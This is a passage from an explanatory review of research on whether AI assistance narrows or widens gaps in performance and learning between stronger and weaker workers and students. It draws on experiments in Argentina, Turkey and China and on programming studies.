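Predicting an AI tool's effect therefore requires knowing which task it does, how good it is at that task compared with each worker, and whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other. If the AI were better than both workers at both tasks, their outputs would be equal. Benzell and Myers caution that real jobs will still include tasks that AI cannot do, and that workers will still differ in skill at them.

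People who are good at one mental skill are usually good at others. Among 1,618 employed Americans, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between mathematics and verbal SAT scores, and the correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. They tentatively suggest that this is why most experiments so far have found levelling. The AI in these experiments was better than the weakest workers but not better than the best, and the best workers tended to be better at everything.

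Skills may be correlated differently within a single firm than in the population. If a firm hires people who are about equally productive, those who are worse at one task must be better at the other. The same tool could then narrow gaps in the population and widen them in the firm. Similarly, a school that takes all the children in its area should resemble the population, and a university that selects by overall marks should be more like the firm.

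The model cannot explain why some people do worse with AI, because its workers never use the AI for a task they could do better themselves. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that the Kenyan results conflict with this assumption and suggest that some people misjudge what the AI can do. In the first example, if the weaker worker relied on an AI whose research skill was only 1, their output would fall from 4 to √(1 × 4) = 2, and the gap would grow from 8 to 10. Knowing when to rely on the AI is therefore also a skill, and the Kenyan results suggest that stronger performers may have more of it.

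### Where studying fits in

The contrast between school and work may therefore come partly from differences in the tasks. Homework resembles the professionals' press releases, because a student can hand in the AI's answer. Studying with a chatbot is more like running a business with one. The student has to decide what to ask, whether to believe the answer and what to do with it, and may not discover a mistake until the exam. If people with more skill make these decisions better in both settings, AI could favour them in some offices as well as some classrooms.

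The debating competition falls between the two. Students prepared with ChatGPT, as they might for an exam, and then had to speak for themselves and respond to an opponent. The stronger students gained more, as they did in the Python experiments, but there were few scholarship holders, so this is weak support for the comparison. The Kenyan trial is larger and more convincing, but it is only one trial, and several others found levelling.

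Even if the tasks were identical, work and education would still differ because exams measure unaided performance. Skill is fixed in Benzell and Myers's model, which leaves out learning. In the model, an AI can replace a worker's skill at research but cannot make the worker better or worse at it.

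## Whether the gap stays closed when the AI is taken away

Workplace studies mostly score people while they have AI, and education studies mostly score them without it, so the two literatures differ in both whom they study and what they measure. An experiment that scores the same people with and without AI can separate these differences. If the gap narrows while people have AI and returns when they lose it, workers and students may respond to AI in much the same way.

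*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing capabilities from forming new ones, and argues that current data on AI adoption reveal far more about the former. A company can easily count the problems its support agents solve in an hour, but it has little reason to switch off their AI assistant and test them. The customer-support outages provided such a test by accident, though the economists did not break down those results by the agents' skill level.

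Two experiments, one with adults in Argentina and one in a Turkish high school, compared stronger and weaker participants both with and without AI.

### A business task in Argentina

In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, participants used a short report, a chart and a table to work out what was going wrong at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They then wrote an email to their imaginary boss with a diagnosis and a solution. Right after submitting it, everyone answered follow-up questions without the assistant. The boss, who had not yet read the email, asked for the root cause of the problem, and participants explained it in their own words. This answer counted for half the follow-up score, and two multiple-choice questions, one about the chart and one about a fact from the report, counted for a quarter each.

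The table shows the average scores. On each test, zero is the average of the less educated participants who worked without AI.

| Average score, in SD | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email task, no AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Email task, with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Follow-up, for those who had no AI earlier | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Follow-up, for those who had AI earlier | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

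The assistant closed three-quarters of the gap on the email task. On the follow-up, the gap was a third smaller among people who had been given the assistant, but this difference of 0.100 SD could easily be chance (p = 0.398). Based on the standard error, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a narrowing of about 0.33 SD to a widening of about 0.13 SD.

On the follow-up test, taken without the assistant, the gap among people who had used it earlier was 0.200, smaller than the gap among people who took the same test and never had AI. The earlier gap of 0.139 comes from a different test, so the two figures don't show that the gap grew once the assistant was gone.

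On average, neither group did worse on the follow-up after working with the assistant. Less educated people who had worked with it scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had not, a statistically significant gain. More educated people who had worked with it scored 0.071 SD higher, which may be chance. But the less educated people who had worked with the assistant lost their lead over more educated people who had worked alone. On the email task, they scored 1.242 SD, against 0.548 for the more educated. On the follow-up, they scored 0.171, against 0.300, although that difference may also be chance (p = 0.131).

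The less educated participants may have remembered an answer rather than learned a skill. With the assistant, 84 percent of them identified the root cause in their email, compared with 50 percent without it. The follow-up asked for the same root cause minutes later, and the gain came from that question. Neither group did better on the multiple-choice questions. Cruces and colleagues say that gains "carry over" and avoid the word "learning", because the test came immediately after the task and nobody had to solve a new problem. Most of the narrowing of the gap disappeared in the unaided test, even though the test strongly favoured AI by letting anyone who remembered the assistant's diagnosis repeat it.

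### Heavy use with and without effort

The May 2026 version of the paper examines which participants retained something. Cruces and colleagues split the 562 people with access to the assistant at the median twice, once by how much of the task they had asked it to help with and once by how long they had spent on the task, a rough measure of effort.

| People with access to the assistant | Email task, in SD | Follow-up, in SD |
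|---|---|---|
| Much AI help, more time | 1.878 | 0.732 |
| Much AI help, less time | 1.972 | 0.065 |
| Little AI help, more time | 0.926 | 0.490 |
| Little AI help, less time | 0.554 | −0.154 |

Among heavy users of the assistant, those who spent more time wrote emails no better than those who spent less, but they scored far higher on the follow-up. Cruces and colleagues write in their abstract that follow-up performance was substantially higher only when people combined intensive AI use with sustained effort. "Only" is too strong, because people who spent more time and got little help from the AI also did well. Time on the task seems to have mattered more than the amount of help.

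Participants chose how long to spend, so conscientious people may have both taken longer and remembered more. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for education, age, gender, employment and work experience, but none of these is a measure of conscientiousness.

Differences in effort do not explain why the more educated stayed ahead, since heavy AI use with little time spent was about as common among the less educated (21 percent) as among the more educated (24 percent). The more educated scored about 0.39 SD higher on the follow-up among heavy users who spent more time, but only about 0.08 SD higher among those who spent less. Perhaps people with more schooling get more out of studying the same answer, but the four groups compared had only about 50 to 90 people each, and the analysis was exploratory.

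### Practice and exams in Turkey

The Turkish experiment is a better test of learning because students had to solve new problems without the AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025).

In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic on the board. Students then worked on practice problems and took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

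The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. The control classes had only their textbook and notes. Other classes also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot that would usually solve a problem on request. The rest had a guarded tutor using the same model. Its instructions contained the correct solution and a teacher-written list of common student mistakes.

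Control students averaged 28 points out of 100 in practice and 32 in the exam. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 13.7 points, or 48 percent, and the guarded tutor raised them by 36.1 points, or 127 percent. In the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 5.4 points, or 17 percent, lower than the control group. Those who had used the guarded tutor scored 0.4 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said that the effects "move in opposite directions depending on what you measure".

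The percentages look large partly because the average scores were low. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 0.48 standard deviations and lowered exam scores by about 0.19.

The 2024 working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* also gives separate results for students whose grades the previous year were above and below the median.

| Effect compared with no AI, in points out of 100 | Lower earlier grades | Higher earlier grades | Change in the gap |
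|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot, practice | +17.8 | +10.1 | −7.7 |
| Plain chatbot, exam | −4.2 | −6.8 | −2.6 |
| Guarded tutor, practice | +38.0 | +34.3 | −3.7 |
| Guarded tutor, exam | −1.4 | +0.5 | +1.9 |

Of the four changes in the gap, only the fall of 7.7 points is statistically significant. During practice with the plain chatbot, the weaker students gained most, as the weaker workers did in the levelling studies. In the exam, both groups did worse, and the stronger students' scores seem to have fallen slightly more. The plain chatbot therefore harmed learning on average, but its effect on the exam gap is unclear, with a margin of error that runs from a narrowing of about 7 points to a widening of about 2.

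A comparison in points may understate the harm to weaker students. A student who would have scored 20 loses 21 percent of their marks if their score falls by 4.2 points, while one who would have scored 45 loses about 15 percent if theirs falls by 6.8. The exam average was 32, so some of the weakest students may have had few marks to lose.

The guarded tutor prevented the loss but did not help weaker students catch up. Its estimated effect was to widen the exam gap by 1.9 points, with a margin of error from 3 points narrower to 7 points wider. The Turkish trial, which unlike the Taipei trial included classes without a tutor, showed no sign that holding back answers narrows the learning gap.

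### Why the practice results did not last

Many of the Turkish students appear to have copied the plain chatbot's answers. Depending on the session, about half to two-thirds of students' first messages just asked for the answer or repeated the question. When Bastani and colleagues asked the chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Students did worse in practice on problems where it tended to make reasoning errors. If they had studied those faulty solutions, they should also have done worse on the matching exam problems, but the researchers found no evidence that they did.

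If the gap narrows because students copy answers, it is unlikely to stay narrow in the exam. The students who used the plain chatbot did not notice the difference, since they rated their learning and exam performance about as highly as the control group did.

Bastani and colleagues also measured how unequal the marks were within each class, and concluded that AI's reduction of the "skill gap" did not persist. They used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is calculated here by squaring each student's share of the class's total marks and adding up the results. Both AI tools lowered the index during practice, but neither had a significant effect on it in the exam.

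This index is a poor measure of a gap because it can fall when everyone gains the same number of points. Suppose two students score 20 and 40. Their shares of the total are one-third and two-thirds, and the index is about 0.56. If both gain 40 points, they score 60 and 80, and the index falls to about 0.51 although they are still 20 points apart. This may be why the guarded tutor, which raised practice scores most, also lowered the index most without significantly narrowing the gap between students with higher and lower earlier grades. Comparing students by earlier grades gives better evidence, and for the plain chatbot it supports the same conclusion, that the gap narrowed during practice but not detectably in the exam.

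### Software engineers and a new library

Trained workers can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software engineers write programs with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code). According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio.

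After a ten-minute warm-up, the engineers had 35 minutes to build two features. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used. The engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent, while those without it averaged 67 percent (p = 0.01). The difference was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

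The company trials in which junior developers gained most from coding assistants measured how much work they finished, whereas Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge. The developers in those trials were also doing their ordinary jobs, while Shen and Tamkin's engineers were using something new to them. The assistant did not make these engineers significantly faster. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work people already know how to do and also make new skills harder to learn.

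Anthropic's account does not break down the results by experience, and 52 people would be too few for a precise comparison. None of the engineers had used Trio, so in terms of prior knowledge they were all beginners. The experiment is evidence that workers can learn less with AI, but not that the least experienced workers lose the most learning.

As in Argentina, people who produced similar work could retain very different amounts. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the engineers who used AI by how they had used it. Four had the assistant write all the code and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86 percent. Seven asked only about concepts and averaged 65 percent, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. These groups are far too small to show that one way of working is better than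 another.

### Ten minutes of fractions

A larger set of experiments gives a better estimate of the average loss. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested 1,222 people on fractions and reading comprehension. In the first experiment, some participants had GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57 percent of those last problems, while the control group solved 73 percent.

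Excluding anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems probably exaggerated that difference. People who struggled with fractions could meet this requirement by asking GPT-5, but not by working alone. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI.

The second experiment used a pre-test to decide whom to exclude, and the difference shrank to 6 percentage points (0.19 SD), about the same as the loss in the Turkish exam. Part of this difference may reflect less willingness to try rather than less skill, because participants could skip problems and earned nothing extra for right answers. In the first experiment, participants who had lost the AI skipped more of the final problems than the control group did, but in the second the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

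The second experiment also provides some evidence on whether weaker people are more likely to let AI do the work. Of those who had AI, 61 percent said they used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints or clarification and 77 percent for the control group. These groups had done about equally well on the pre-test, so the people who asked for answers do not seem to have started out weaker. But the pre-test had only three easy problems, so it could hardly distinguish good performers from excellent ones.

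### Comparing the same outcome

The Argentine and Turkish results are easier to compare in standard deviations. In the table, a negative number means AI narrowed the gap. The margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Experiment | Change in the gap with AI available | Change in the gap afterwards, without AI | Margin of error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruces and colleagues, by education | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.33 to +0.13 |
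| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot, by earlier grades | −0.27 | −0.09 | −0.26 to +0.08 |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor, by earlier grades | −0.13 | +0.07 | −0.11 to +0.25 |

AI narrowed the gap between Turkish students while they practised with it, as it usually has between workers. Among Argentine adults, most of the narrowing disappeared once they lost the assistant. In both experiments, the unaided gap ended up close to where it would have been without AI. These results contradict the general claim that AI narrows gaps between workers but not between students. Much of the difference between studies of workers and studies of students seems to come from whether researchers measured performance with or without AI.

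The average effects still differ. The Argentine adults retained a little, while the Turkish students with the plain chatbot learned less than the control group. The follow-up questions probably explain part of the difference, because the Argentines could repeat a diagnosis they had just seen, whereas the Turkish students could not reuse an answer. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) also found higher homework scores and lower exam scores in Chinese secondary schools.

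Lehmann and colleagues also tested people without AI, so the choice of outcome cannot explain why the gap widened in their Python experiments. Their estimate of the widening, about 0.6 SD, is imprecise but lies well outside all three margins of error in the table. They also divided students by a pre-test in the subject, whereas the Argentine and Turkish researchers used education and earlier grades. Students who know the subject may benefit from AI in a way that students with good grades in general do not. The lessons differed too, since the Python students could use AI to get through more exercises while the Argentines all had a single task.

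The choice of outcome also doesn't explain why the gap between Kenyan business owners widened while they still had the AI, so some of the disagreement is about performance with the AI.

It is uncertain whether levelling would also vanish among people in an established job. The Argentine task took about ten minutes, while the support agents who worked faster during outages had used their assistant for months. To find out whether the weakest of those agents had caught up permanently, researchers would have to switch off the assistant for a random sample of agents and compare them, at each level of earlier skill, with similar agents who had never had it.

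## Why prior knowledge might change what a student gets from AI

In the Python experiments, the students who started ahead learned more from the same chatbot. Researchers have suggested that students who know more ask better questions, notice more of the AI's mistakes, get more from its explanations and are better at judging when they still need practice. Any of these advantages would widen the learning gap. But beginners need explanations more than advanced students do, and psychologists have repeatedly found that guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who know the subject well.

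### Asking a useful question

Students who are stuck have to tell the chatbot what they need help with. *Analyzing Undergraduate Problem-Solving in Physics Through Interaction With an AI Chatbot* (2025) distinguishes broad questions, such as "What should I do next?", from specific ones, such as "Should I use conservation of energy here?" A student who has never heard of conservation of energy cannot ask whether it applies. If specific questions bring better answers, students with more knowledge should learn more from a chatbot that only responds to questions. Their advantage should shrink when the software guides the student, as in the Taipei course.

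The most direct evidence comes from beginners who described a program in English so that a language model could write it. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) found that many kept adding detail to a failing description when they should have started again. It also suggested that the models worked better with the technical terms that experts use. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Substance Beats Style* by varying the vocabulary. Poor vocabulary was associated with failure but did not seem to cause it. Descriptions succeeded more often when they contained the information the model needed.

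Beginners therefore seem not to know which details matter, and knowing this depends partly on knowing how to program. However, these studies measured whether the AI produced working code, not what the students learned. Newer models may also handle vague requests better, which would reduce the advantage of writing clear ones.

How students ask AI for help also depends on the task. *What the submission does not show* (2026) analysed 429 prompts that 23 students wrote while doing mathematics. Of the 15 students who completed all three tasks, only five kept the same main type of request throughout, such as asking the AI to explain a term or check an idea. Prior knowledge can't fully explain how students ask if the same student asks differently across tasks.

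### Noticing when the AI is wrong

In an early study, *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) observed stronger and weaker students using AI differently. They watched 21 students from one introductory course at a small American university write a C++ program to read a list of numbers and report whether more were positive or negative. Students had 35 minutes and could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. They thought aloud while the researchers tracked their eye movements.

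Eleven students showed no sign of losing track of the problem, while ten others struggled. One of the eleven ignored 18 of Copilot's 20 suggestions and finished in under seven minutes. Among those who struggled, one student got a suggestion from Copilot to use separate variables for a few numbers, then wrote a program that could handle only four numbers and passed one of 25 tests. Another said they used ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver", but copied its code and then asked the researcher how a loop stops. The students who struggled accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions, and the others accepted about a quarter. Students with lower course grades tended to have more of the difficulties that the AI tools introduced (r = −0.50).

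Twenty of the 21 students finished. In an earlier study that used the same problem without AI, 11 of 31 students ran out of time. The two groups came from different courses, but the comparison suggests that AI narrowed the gap in finishing the task, as it often does in workplaces. Prather and colleagues describe a widening gap in understanding, which they judged from what students did and said. They did not measure learning, and they acknowledge that their sample was too small to tell whether earlier programming experience made a difference. The grades are also an imperfect measure of prior knowledge, because students earned them in a course that had used AI since the first day.

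The review *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) interprets the study as showing that poor AI suggestions can lead struggling students further off course. It adds that fluent answers may be most persuasive to students who know too little to challenge them. If this were the main reason the gap widens, the gap should widen most where the AI makes the most mistakes.

The available tests do not support the idea that undetected errors drive the gap. In the courses that Yi and colleagues studied, GPT-4o made more mistakes in game theory than in Python, yet in game theory, students with more prior knowledge benefited hardly more from having AI than students with less. In the Turkish experiment, the chatbot's mistakes harmed students' performance during practice, but there was no sign that this harm carried over to the exam. That result is an average, so it could hide losses among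 the weakest students.

### Making use of an explanation

Students may learn more from an explanation when they can connect it to what they already know. If so, the gap would widen even when everyone asks for explanations and the AI makes no mistakes. In the Python experiments, asking for explanations seemed to help students who had programmed before more than those who hadn't, which is consistent with this prediction.

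Similarly, according to Contractor and Reyes, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. Workplace studies usually find the reverse, that novices benefit most from AI. Seniority is only a rough measure of knowledge, but the result suggests that AI can narrow the gap in the quality of staff's work while senior staff learn more.

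In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people learned a problem-solving strategy either by themselves or with explanations. Explanations from a language model gave them no advantage over learning alone. Short explanations by experts mainly helped those who had performed better at the start. The paper calls this comparison exploratory. It suggests that the model's longer explanations took more effort than the task itself.

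*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested AI tutoring only on learners with low prior knowledge. Explaining the correct answer did not reliably teach them more than just showing it, though they rated explanations as more effective. Adding a personalized explanation to a generic one made no detectable difference. One possible reason explanations did not reliably help more, according to the paper, is that beginners cannot follow elaborate ones. The experiment cannot show whether advanced learners would have benefited more, because none took part.

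### The expertise reversal effect

The main argument that AI narrows learning gaps comes from *cognitive load theory*, which the psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s. People can hold only a few new pieces of information in mind at once, but knowledge in long-term memory lets them treat many pieces as one. A beginner solving 4x + 3 = 19 has to keep track of the goal, the current line and the rule for moving a number across, which may leave no attention for learning the method. A *worked example* shows each step of the solution, so the beginner can study how the method works instead of searching for the next step.

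Someone who has solved hundreds of such equations sees at once that x is 4. The worked example adds work for them, because they have to read each step and match it to a method they already know. Guidance therefore helps less as knowledge grows, and it can even hurt learning. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. It predicts that advanced students may learn more with less help, which is a stronger claim than that they have less to gain.

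In *Self-explanation in the domain of statistics*, some students studied worked-out arguments about statistics, while others formulated their own. Students with low prior knowledge gained the most conceptual understanding from studying the worked-out arguments, and those with high prior knowledge gained the most from formulating arguments.

A chatbot can produce a worked example for almost any exercise, which should help beginners most and narrow the gap if students study the example. Research on worked examples gives students the example to study, whereas a student using ChatGPT can hand in its solution without reading it. In Turkey, the plain chatbot seemed to harm stronger students slightly more, as the effect predicts, but that difference could be due to chance. The results for the Socratic reading chatbot fit the effect better, because it helped weaker readers and may have held back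 stronger ones. Advanced students can usually avoid being held back by not opening the chatbot, but in that experiment they had to answer its questions.

This effect is a problem for tutors that never show a solution. They may suit students who can already work it out, but they withhold from beginners the kind of help that the statistics experiment suggests beginners need. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, researchers similarly expected a Socratic tutor to take beginners more time without teaching them more. Instead, it guided them to correct 64 percent of their errors, and the researchers concluded that a tutor that steps in after a mistake can build the skills students are practising. Answering a question about one mistake may be much easier for a beginner than constructing a whole argument.

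Cognitive load theory can also explain why longer explanations help beginners so little. Beginners should benefit from guidance that reduces how much they have to keep in mind, but several paragraphs from a chatbot may increase it. Whether AI guidance narrows the gap would then depend partly on the length and form of its explanations.

### Knowing what you have not learned

Students also have to decide when to stop practising, and those who know little about a subject may be poor judges of how little they know. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) describes the best-known evidence, from Kruger and Dunning (1999), in which people who scored in the bottom quarter on a test placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 percentile points too high. If AI made this overconfidence worse, weaker students would stop practising too early and fall further behind.

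Prather and colleagues thought they saw AI remove the clearest sign that a student doesn't understand, which is failing to finish the program. Nine of the ten students who struggled reached a working program with AI's help, but most of the ten seemed to think they understood more than they did. In the earlier study without AI, the students who failed knew that they had failed.

Later work suggests that stronger students misjudge themselves too. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) compared three kinds of help in a more advanced computing course. Generative AI raised students' confidence more than one of the alternatives did, but led to the worst quiz results of the three. The researchers had suspected that students at this level would be more careful in judging their understanding of the concepts. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*,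 Koch (2026) concludes from a range of studies that AI makes self-assessment less accurate and flattens the usual relationship between skill and confidence. If AI makes strong and weak students equally overconfident, that overconfidence may lower average learning without widening the gap.

AI does not always make students overconfident, either. A week after the Middlebury session, Contractor and Reyes asked students how they had done on the unaided test. Students with and without earlier access to AI both guessed about 37 or 38 percent, but the actual average was 51. Those without access thought AI would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, far more than the 3.9 points reported in the October 2026 version of the paper. Those who had been allowed AI estimated its effect at 3.0 points. Experience with AI seems to have made students' expectations more realistic, although these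 averages do not show whether the weakest students were as accurate as the rest.

Students' behaviour may reveal more than their self-ratings. *RelianceScope* (2026) examined 427 segments of conversation between students and a chatbot, and compared those about knowledge the student already had with those about knowledge the student lacked. Students relied on the chatbot in much the same way for both, although a student who judged their own knowledge well might let it handle the familiar parts and work harder on the rest. The paper suggests that students may not have recognized the gaps in their knowledge, or that the chatbot encouraged the same behaviour by responding in the same way throughout.

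*The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) found that how people writing in English as a foreign language used AI depended on their proficiency. Stronger writers mainly used it to refine their vocabulary and correct errors. Weaker writers used it for content and organization, and as those improved, the share of AI-generated text rose. The weaker writers were therefore getting the most help with skills the stronger ones had already mastered, and may have practised those skills less.

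Doubt can also lead students to practise more. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 148 students learning to write mathematical proofs. Students with less confidence in their ability were more likely to be frequent users of an AI tool that reviewed their proofs, and frequent use was associated with higher exam scores. Confidence differs from prior knowledge, but the two may be related, since students with higher grades were also more confident in the C++ course (r = 0.55). AI could narrow the gap this way if weaker students know they need help and the tool responds to their own attempts. The higher exam scores do not prove that it did, because students chose how much to use the tool.

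### Is using AI a separate skill?

Anand and Idan argue that what matters is *AI interaction competence*, the ability to write precise prompts, filter and verify the answers, and refine the request. In their three-day experiment with 179 participants, mostly engineering undergraduates, those with ChatGPT averaged 56 percent on the final exam, and those with conventional resources averaged 48 percent.

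Anand and Idan found that interaction competence, or skill at using AI, significantly predicted who benefited more from ChatGPT (p < 0.05), while grades and prior knowledge did not. They do not report how much more the skilled participants gained. Novices benefited more than advanced participants, but only if they were skilled at using AI.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers measured the skill. According to one passage, participants rated it in a survey before the study. According to another, participants did not rate it and the researchers inferred it from behaviour, but the paper describes no task that would have revealed it. A self-rating might partly reflect confidence or enthusiasm. Another weakness is that 20 people left the group without ChatGPT before the final exam, compared with only nine in the group with it.

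The paper concludes that AI reduced inequality by prior knowledge, but its exploratory results suggest the opposite. Among participants without ChatGPT, those who knew least at the start gained most. With ChatGPT, gains were more even across levels of prior knowledge, and people with very low prior knowledge got no obvious advantage. Conventional resources therefore helped novices catch up more than ChatGPT did. The effect of ChatGPT grew with prior knowledge, which widens the gap, though this result was not statistically significant.

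Interaction competence was also related to prior knowledge, with a correlation of 0.46 with test performance. Some overlap was almost inevitable, because the participants were using a language model to learn about language models. The pre-test included questions about prompting and about "hallucinations", the false statements that such models produce. Someone who understood these things knew more about the subject and had a better idea of how to use the tool. Subject knowledge and skill with the tool might overlap less in biology or history.

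The best clue to what the skill involves is the roadmap some novices received, which listed the essential topics and the order to study them in.

| Novices studying with ChatGPT | Average exam score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 38% | 22 points |
| Roadmap of topics | 45% | 14 points |
| An extra hour of study a day | 37% | 22 points |

The roadmap raised scores by about a third of a standard deviation and reduced their spread, although the evidence for the higher average is weak (p between 0.05 and 0.10). It seemed to help people with low interaction competence most, but the evidence for this is similarly weak. The roadmap outlined the subject and gave no advice on prompting. If it can make up for poor skill with AI, part of that skill is probably knowing what there is to ask about.

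Experience with AI also matters. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025), school pupils who were more frequent users of AI wrote slightly better prompts on their first try (r = 0.27), and after practice and feedback, more pupils included the background to their question. But students with more AI experience may also know more about the subject. In the C++ course, students who had programmed before also reported more experience with AI (r = 0.62), so comparing students by programming experience partly compares them by AI experience, and vice versa.

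Checking an answer seems harder to teach than writing a prompt. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons in AI literacy improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. An earlier study it cites found that a short course did not stop people from relying on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. Even students taught to be sceptical of every answer need some knowledge of the subject to recognize a wrong one, or another way to check it, such as running the code.

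## What happens over months of ordinary use

Students who know how to learn with AI may still use it just to finish their homework. In most experiments, researchers supply the tool and set the tasks, and many end after an hour or a term. At home, students choose their own chatbot, decide how much of the work to give it, and may do so for years. Two large studies from 2026 examine this everyday use with records from schools and learning software.

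### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues collected records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 from a county in central China. The records cover 30 school months between September 2022 and June 2025, though only ninth- and twelfth-graders have data for the whole period. They include weekly homework scores, the time students spent on each assignment, and monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects. In June 2025, the local education bureau asked students when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. About 80 percent had used it by then, up from almost none in 2022. The most popular tools included the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek.

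Because students started using AI in different months, the researchers could use difference-in-differences, the method from the customer-support study. For students who started in March 2024, for example, they compared February exam scores with scores in each later month, then subtracted the change over the same months among students who never took up AI. If the first group fell from 100 to 82 while the second rose from 100 to 101, the estimated effect would be −19.

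This method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that adopters' scores would have moved in step with the other students' scores if they had not adopted AI. The two groups can start at different levels. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because the scores adopters would have had without AI can't be observed. Strömberg and colleagues did check the ten months before adoption, when the two groups' scores moved together and differed by only about 0.2 percent on average.

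Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and their exam scores were 20 percent lower. Their time per assignment had fallen by 30 percent, from 64 minutes to about 45. Scores are expressed as a percentage of the average among students who were not using AI at the time.

Bastani and colleagues found the same reversal in Turkey within a single 90-minute session. In China, the loss was small in the first month and took about six months to reach its full size. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the Chinese students first had to work out how to get their homework done with general-purpose tools. Students who have not learned one month's material may also find the next month's harder to follow.

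Losses on the two entrance exams took longer to build up. The Zhongkao decides which senior high school a student attends, and the Gaokao decides college admission. Both cover several years of material, so a student who took up AI in January 2025 had already learned most of it. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24 percent lower on the Zhongkao and 18 percent lower on the Gaokao. The average loss among all adopters, many of whom had started recently, was 7 percent on each exam.

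The entrance-exam estimates are less certain than the monthly ones. Students take each entrance exam only once, so the researchers used an ordinary monthly exam as the baseline and could not check for parallel trends. The two-year figures also depend on the small minority of students who were using AI by mid-2023, and these students may have been unusual.

### Stronger students lost more

Strömberg and colleagues divided students into thirds by their average exam score in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. These scores were available for the 8,466 students who were in grades 9 and 12 in 2025. Because they cover school subjects that the students went on studying, they measure prior knowledge more directly than an admission test does, though they average all subjects together.

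| Effect of adopting AI, in percent of the average score without AI | Bottom third | Top third | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly exams, after 6 to 10 months | −16 | −24 | −8 |
| Entrance exams, after two years or more | −11 | −18 | −7 |

The learning gap between the top and bottom thirds of AI users narrowed by 8 points, about half a standard deviation, on the monthly exams. It narrowed because strong students lost more, not because weak students improved. In most workplace studies, weaker workers did improve. The percentages are relative to the average of all students without AI, so they don't show whether the top third also lost more in proportion to its own scores.

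The pattern is less consistent in a separate analysis of the entrance exams, which includes all adopters, even recent ones. On the Zhongkao, the top third lost about 7.2 points and the bottom third 4.5. On the Gaokao, both lost about 5.5. The evidence that strong students lose more is therefore better for monthly exams and younger students than for the Gaokao, which decides college admission.

The top third's loss was eight points larger than the bottom third's, and earlier adoption explains little of that difference. AI adopters in the top third started two to three months earlier than those in the bottom third. Five months after adoption, the loss was about 25 percent for students measured in early 2023 but 16 percent for those measured in June 2025. At that rate of decline, starting three months earlier would add about one point to the top third's loss.

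Strong students may have been learning more from their homework, so they had more to lose when they stopped doing it. Strömberg and colleagues did not test this explanation. The Turkish results were weak evidence of the same pattern.

The result conflicts with the Python experiments, in which students who started ahead gained most from AI. Those students were paid for correct answers, which gave them an immediate reason to learn. The Chinese students had homework to hand in, and the next exam could be weeks away. Strong students may be better at learning from a chatbot when they try to, but they can just as easily have it do their homework.

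### Homework outsourcing

Strömberg and colleagues call having AI complete assignments *homework outsourcing*. They could not see students' conversations with chatbots, so they inferred outsourcing from how long students took. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes per assignment, and those who took longer got better marks on both homework and exams. The researchers counted AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who took less than 45 as outsourcing fully.

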